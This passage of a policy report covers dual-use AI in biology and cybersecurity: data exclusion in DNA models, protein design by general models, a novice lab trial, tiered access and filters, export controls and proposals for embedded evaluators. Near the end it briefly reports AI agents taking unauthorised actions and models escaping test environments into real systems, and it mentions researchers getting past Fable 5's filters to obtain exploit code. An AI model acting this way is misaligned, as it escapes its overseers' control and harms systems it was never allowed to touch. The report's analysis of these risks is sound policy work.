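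The correlation with measured mutation effects rose nearly fivefold and came close to that of a protein model whose developers had excluded no viruses, but it was still weak. Excluding viruses had therefore removed an ability that was already limited in models of this type.

Some relevant information also seems to have survived the exclusion. Wei and colleagues trained a simple predictor on Evo 2's internal activity, without changing the model, and it did about as well as one built on the unfiltered model. The predictor was itself trained on laboratory data from the same viruses, which makes the result less alarming. But the result still suggests that a model can learn general patterns of biology that also apply to organisms missing from its training data.

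Black and colleagues found a smaller effect. On viruses that the model hadn't seen, its predictions improved only slightly, and not significantly more than those of a control version that received extra training on bacteriophages. The model also became slightly better than chance at predicting which mutations would help a virus evade antibodies, but a purpose-built tool was much better.

Narrowing a model makes it safer only if its task doesn't involve the dangerous subject. In this comparison, the narrowest model had the most worrying ability. Scientists build such models for good reasons, such as anticipating new variants, but they have to train them on the kind of data that Evo 2's developers left out.

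Excluding data from training seems to have a less lasting effect in these models than in the largest experiment on language models, where filtered models resisted a lot of retraining. One likely reason is that genetic sequences are already in scientific databases, whereas suitable texts for retraining a language model are hard to assemble. *ViroBench* (2026), a set of tests for DNA models, also found that the variety of organisms in the training data mattered more than model size for work on viruses. That helps explain why exclusion works at first, but it also means a person with the right data may not need a very large model.

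These results concern prediction on a computer, and neither team tested whether the retrained model could design a working virus. *From prompts to genomes* argues that a plausible sequence is very different from a viable one, because a genome's parts must work together and suit the host. Most of the bacteriophage designs failed even though the model's training data included many bacteriophages. However, Black and colleagues note that someone trying to cause harm can tolerate far more failures than someone developing a medicine, so a poor average score doesn't rule out misuse.

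### General models that design proteins

Withholding data from specialised models works only if general models can't do the same work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models can design proteins using reasoning and code.

Designing a protein usually involves choosing a three-dimensional shape and then finding a chain of amino acids that will fold into it. OpenAI asked GPT-6.2 to design small proteins that would bind to five targets, and a partner company tested them. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) reports that 35 of the 322 designs tested (10.9%) showed evidence of binding, with at least one success for every target. In one example, involving an immune system protein, the model first suggested how the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes that would allow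 that fit.

The specialised model RFdiffusion achieved 19% in its original study, compared with 10.9% for GPT-6.2 working with specialised models. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, while the other models supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Sampling error on 322 designs is only about four percentage points either way, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the difference, but one study may have used easier targets than the other.

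A second experiment started from antibodies that already worked. OpenAI's models rewrote the parts that attach to the target, and 128 of 182 new versions of six small antibodies (70%) still bound, as did 179 of 272 fragments from five antibodies used as medicines (66%). Both rates are much higher than the earlier 10.9%, but altering a working antibody is easier than inventing one.

On MotifBench, a computer test of designing proteins around a required feature, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the standard, compared with 27.8% from RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. However, in *accelerating life sciences research with retro biosciences*, about an earlier specialised protein model, OpenAI wrote that computer-only tests are "often of limited value" because they may not translate into real-world usefulness.

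Even so, the result is a problem for rules aimed only at specialised tools. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* defines a biological AI model as one trained on substantial amounts of non-language biological data, such as sequences or structures. This definition covers Evo 2 and ESM3 but would probably miss a general model that reaches similar results by reasoning and programming. A rule based on what a model can do, measured by the same tests for all models, would cover both kinds.

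General models can also operate the specialised ones. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests of an OpenAI model from June 2026, with the company's biological-risk filters switched off. The model got the highest score SecureBio had recorded on three of its four knowledge tests. It was also very good at reproducing published biological AI tools and at protein design. Assessing Evo 2 alone would miss what such a model could do with it. Black and colleagues call this the "daisy-chain" problem, because the output of one tool becomes the input of the next.

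A closed general model can be easier to govern than an open specialised one, even when it is more capable. OpenAI has kept GPT-6 on its own servers and can give vetted biologists more access than other users, whereas Evo 2's developers published their model and had to rely on excluding data.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Language models' scores on biology tests have risen quickly, but a person who wants to make something still has to do the laboratory work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether language models help with that work.

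The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had the internet but no language models. Everyone worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The five tasks represented the skills involved in producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. The staff gave participants goals but no instructions, and the people judging the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

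The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four people with language models did (5.2%), as did five without them (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

That range is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and specialists and experienced forecasters had also predicted much higher rates than the trial found. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its failure to find a significant benefit therefore doesn't show that the models gave no benefit.

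Other measurements point to a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was slightly larger and was statistically significant. The group with models also finished this task about six days earlier, and more of them completed each of 21 of the 22 tracked intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that models raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

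The models were least helpful where the participants needed precise technical answers. In a DNA assembly task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice had little chance of noticing. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Over the eight weeks, the group with models became less convinced that the models helped, while the group without them came to believe more strongly that models would have been useful.

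More than half of the novices learned to grow cells with only the internet, although specialists had expected this to be hard to learn without a teacher. This weakens the case for relying on practical skill as a barrier. The DNA and virus tasks, however, were much harder than expected. Tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, is evidently a stronger barrier at some steps than at others.

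The trial also made the work easier than it would be in practice. Participants didn't have to find a laboratory, buy materials or hide what they were doing, and Hong and colleagues simplified some tasks and kept them separate. But participants also couldn't study at home or ask anyone for help, and a determined group would do both. The trial can't show how much a model would help a trained biologist, who could spot its mistakes and ask better questions. The models it used are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

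### Where developers set the threshold

Anthropic was more worried in 2026 than the trial result alone would suggest. The company uses a lower risk threshold for chemical and biological weapons of known kinds and a higher one for novel weapons. In September it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

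These judgements are compatible with the trial. Both models are much newer than the ones the novices used, and a company deciding on safeguards faces a different question from a scientist reporting an effect. Black and colleagues distinguish between ruling a danger in (confirming that it exists) and ruling it out (showing with enough confidence that it is absent or acceptably unlikely). Hong and colleagues did not rule in a large benefit to novices, but they can't rule one out either, because their trial would probably miss a doubling of the odds. A developer that waited for a statistically significant result might release a dangerous model before getting one.

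The trial is mainly evidence about the lower threshold, since its participants were trying to reproduce established work. GPT-6's protein designs are more relevant to the higher threshold because they involve making something new, but they are far from showing that a model has crossed it. A protein that binds to its target in a laboratory test has passed an early stage of drug development, and the test does not measure whether the same model could design a working weapon.

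## Keeping the capability and restricting who can use it

A developer that can't remove a dangerous skill without losing useful ones can keep the whole model on its own servers and decide who may use which capabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this with their strongest models for security work. This approach preserves more of the benefit than removing knowledge does, but the dangerous capability stays in the model. Safety then depends on who controls the company and how well it restricts its customers' use of the model.

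### One model with two levels of access

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations that defend important software. The two have identical weights, as Anthropic states in the system card, the safety document it published with them.

If one of Fable 5's filters flags a request as being about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers it instead and the user is told. The same happens if someone seems to be collecting answers to train a rival model. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and in the rest Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.

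The biology filter was especially broad and caught most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and was no longer certain this was enough. One reason was a test in which its models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. They did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task. Gene therapy companies want this skill, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

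Even vetted users get only some of the restricted capabilities. Anthropic lifted the cyber filters for its security partners, and planned a programme for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry filters but keep the cyber ones. Filters can therefore give a group of customers one dangerous capability while withholding another. Researchers have also tried to separate capabilities by deleting parts of a network.

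The title of Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is misleading, since the article explains that Anthropic only blocks those capabilities. Anthropic can restore them with almost no effort by switching off a filter, while a customer would have to get past the filters. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours trying to do so without finding a method that worked across a whole class of harmful requests, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent such methods completely, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people using them.

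### From June to the November pause

Anthropic has since changed which uses are public and which are restricted. Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in software but not write exploits for them, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The company still redirects requests to test a network by attacking it, or to search for flaws in compiled programs without their source code. It thus uses a filter to separate finding flaws from exploiting them, which nobody has managed to do cleanly inside a model.

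Anthropic kept the same design in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), announced on 9 November. Both are again the same model, and organisations can apply for Mythos through separate programmes for security and the life sciences.

Redirecting requests to a weaker model works only while that model is much less dangerous, which can change quickly. A table in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that the generally available Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on one cybersecurity test with its model safeguards off, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, a model reserved for vetted organisations. Opus 5.5 therefore needs its own filters, and security teams now have to apply for its advanced cyber capabilities too.

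Three weeks after the 5.2 release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. Its filters "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. Separately, it delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

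The release pause shows that a filter good enough for one model may not be enough for the next. In June Anthropic called its filters robust enough for a general release, but within six months it judged that stronger models needed better ones.

### What legitimate users lose

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and that it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

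Even an accurate filter is likely to block mostly legitimate requests when harmful ones are rare. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one blocked request in a hundred would be harmful.

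The figure of under 5% of sessions also gives little information about which users are most affected. If 4% of sessions involved security or biology research, Anthropic could redirect all of them and still report a figure below 5%. A microbiologist might then hardly be able to use the model, even though most customers would notice no change.

Test scores give a rough idea of how much the filters reduce performance in other work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its filters on and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. On a test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap that could easily be chance. Both losses are small compared with the damage from most unlearning methods, but neither test measures what security teams and biologists lose.

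Anthropic says the filters have improved. With Fable 5.1, it reported 60% fewer wrongly blocked requests in cybersecurity. It also reported that its biology filters intervened 85% less often on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology than at Fable 5's release, though Anthropic still redirected research in the life sciences. Part of the gain in cybersecurity came from allowing the search for vulnerabilities, which Anthropic had earlier blocked as ambiguous. That part reflects a change in policy and doesn't necessarily mean the filter got better at telling attackers from defenders.

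### Who counts as a defender

OpenAI has relied more on checking who its users are. In April 2026 it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refused vetted users less often. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams once they had passed identity checks. The later GPT-5.5 also refused vetted users less often, but OpenAI continued to restrict requests that could enable real-world harm. By August OpenAI had two tiers, called Blue and Red, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

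In November the company became more cautious. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find exploitable vulnerabilities and confirm that they are real, while staying within limits the researcher sets. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that only a small number of approved customers would get it at first. If OpenAI gave this extra training to a separate copy of the weights, the model everyone else uses never received it. That would be a modest form of separation, although the general model would still have whatever attack skill came with its programming ability.

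Anthropic began with a much smaller group. Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders, grew in June from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks said that a capability limited to 200 organisations "barely moves the needle" for the industry.

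Boehm's number probably understates the benefit, because a patch from one large software maker can protect millions of people who never use the model. But this does little for a hospital with its own old software or an independent researcher without a known employer. Access has also depended on nationality. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, only US organisations could use it, and the company was still working with the US government to admit partners abroad.

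### Nineteen days without Fable

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

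The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's filters. The model had then identified several vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that the finding exposed nothing unusual. In its tests, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight other models it tried, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. This is Anthropic's account of its own product, but a false claim would be risky because other developers' models are easy to check.

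Anthropic still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon method in more than 99% of cases. The filter also flags harmless programming requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The episode showed that a government can stop access to a closed model almost at once and later restore it, but that this power is crude without an agreed measure of how severe a safeguard bypass is. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have started to draft one. They would score each bypass method on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it permits, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's description, the Amazon finding would score very low on how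 much it adds to existing tools.

Foreign customers lost a service overnight because of a decision in Washington, much as India lost its American reactor fuel. Some governments may see that as a reason to want their own models.

### When the weights or the answers get out

Nobody could have suspended an open-weight model in this way. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July, which left only four days for its findings to change the plan. After that, a warning could help defenders prepare but couldn't affect copies that people had already downloaded. Moonshot also can't monitor or log how people use those copies, or block a user.

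Open-weight models also appeal to defenders whom Anthropic and OpenAI leave out, because these defenders can use such a model in any country without applying to anyone, and no one can take it away. The AI Security Institute estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months. If so, restricted access gives selected defenders a head start of only months, which has no value unless they use it to repair software.

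Capability may also spread by distillation, in which another model is trained on a closed model's answers. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but doing it to a competitor's model without permission is disputed. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities for models in "authoritarian countries", and that people who do this often use thousands of fake accounts. It regards distillation as a safety risk because the copy may lack adequate safeguards.

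These claims need some caution, as does the White House science adviser's accusation that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on an Anthropic model's outputs. Anthropic competes with the labs it complains about. Its announcements for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 don't name a lab, give evidence an outsider could check, or include a reply from anyone accused. A model can also pick up another model's style without anyone deliberately copying it, since the web now contains a lot of AI-written text.

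If rivals train their models on another model's answers as often as Anthropic says, filters give only partial protection, because a rival that collected only good answers about ordinary programming might still gain some attack skill. Anthropic has made large-scale copying harder by redirecting suspicious requests and limiting what new accounts can do, but a developer that sells answers can't stop customers from learning from them.

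### Who checks the developer

Restricted access also assumes that the developer will use its control well. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic secretly limited how useful the model was for AI research. It reversed the policy the day after the launch, when researchers accused it of "secret sabotage". Customers could not easily tell a deliberate limit from a weakness in the model. The company can also change its own rules. The Next Web reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a 2023 pledge never to train a model without adequate safety measures already in place, and committed only to matching its competitors' efforts.

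A filter on customers' requests also doesn't restrict the developer's own use of the model or stop a thief who copies the weights. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its agents had taken unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused some training, as well as outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models. Johnson reports that models from several companies escaped their test environments that summer and in some cases broke into real systems.

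Restricted access is a form of governed latency, but it differs from nuclear safeguards mainly in whom the inspectors watch:

| | Nuclear safeguards | Restricted access to AI models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is watched | The government that owns the plant | Mostly the developer's customers |
| Basis | A treaty and a binding inspection agreement | Company policy and voluntary agreements, with occasional government orders |
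| Inspection | Visits, seals and cameras, with monthly checks of highly enriched uranium | Automatic checks on requests as they arrive |
| Accounting | Inspectors weigh and sample the material | The developer normally keeps records of use for 30 days |
| Undeclared activity | Wider access under the Additional Protocol, if the state has accepted it | Outside evaluators inside the company, if the company invites them |
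| Response to a breach | The IAEA's board makes a formal finding | The company blocks the user, or a government stops access |

Anthropic can monitor its customers far more closely than the IAEA monitors an enrichment plant, but outsiders know much less about Anthropic than inspectors know about a declared plant. Accounting is also weaker for AI, and better rules can't fully fix that. If someone diverts uranium, the remaining stock weighs less than it should, but copying a file leaves the original intact.

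Customers have objected to the records too, because these can contain trade secrets. This is a small version of the disclosure problem that Vaynman and Volpe found in arms control. Anthropic's answer is to leave the records in storage that the customer controls and monitor them there automatically. By default, the customer does any human review. This protects secrets, but a customer that intends misuse would be reviewing its own records, so detecting the misuse would depend heavily on the automatic monitoring.

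The closest equivalent to a nuclear inspector in AI is an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei proposed this for the whole industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic already published long reports on its models' risks, but he wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). Anthropic has since brought in the AI evaluator METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Their access could reveal undeclared problems that a test of the finished model would miss. But Anthropic admitted them voluntarily, whereas a state that has signed a safeguards agreement is legally required to let inspectors in.

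### Proposals to make outside checks compulsory

Amodei (2026) wants legislation to close that gap. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlines a law that would apply to all frontier developers, and notes that a White House accord on "super intelligence" has also called for steps like embedded evaluators across the industry. The law would require companies to assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, disclose serious incidents, and admit embedded evaluators. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would have to test the models. The government could block a release, or even training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

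This would bring AI much closer to nuclear safeguards and go further in one respect, because IAEA inspectors can report a violation but can't shut a plant down. The hardest part is deciding what counts as unacceptable. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) supports the assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, expects disputes over blocking decisions because the science of risk assessment is immature, but would still rather have the government make those decisions than the companies. The June suspension suggests that such disputes will be common.

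Amodei also argues that federal rules should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with them shouldn't protect a company from being sued for harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), otherwise a critic of Anthropic's strategy, agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Liability would give companies a reason to fix problems that evaluators overlook, although a lawsuit comes only after the harm has occurred.

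The proposals come from the head of a company they would regulate. That company may know better than anyone what evaluators need to see, but it also has an interest in rules it can easily meet. Johnson reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, called AI regulation a top priority for his party's new majority, so Congress may take it up soon. An American law, though, would reach mainly developers that operate in the United States. It could put inspectors inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but inspecting a lab in Beijing would require an agreement with China. Lifland thinks such an agreement is probably necessary to make the risks very small, and Amodei says little in his outline about how to get one.
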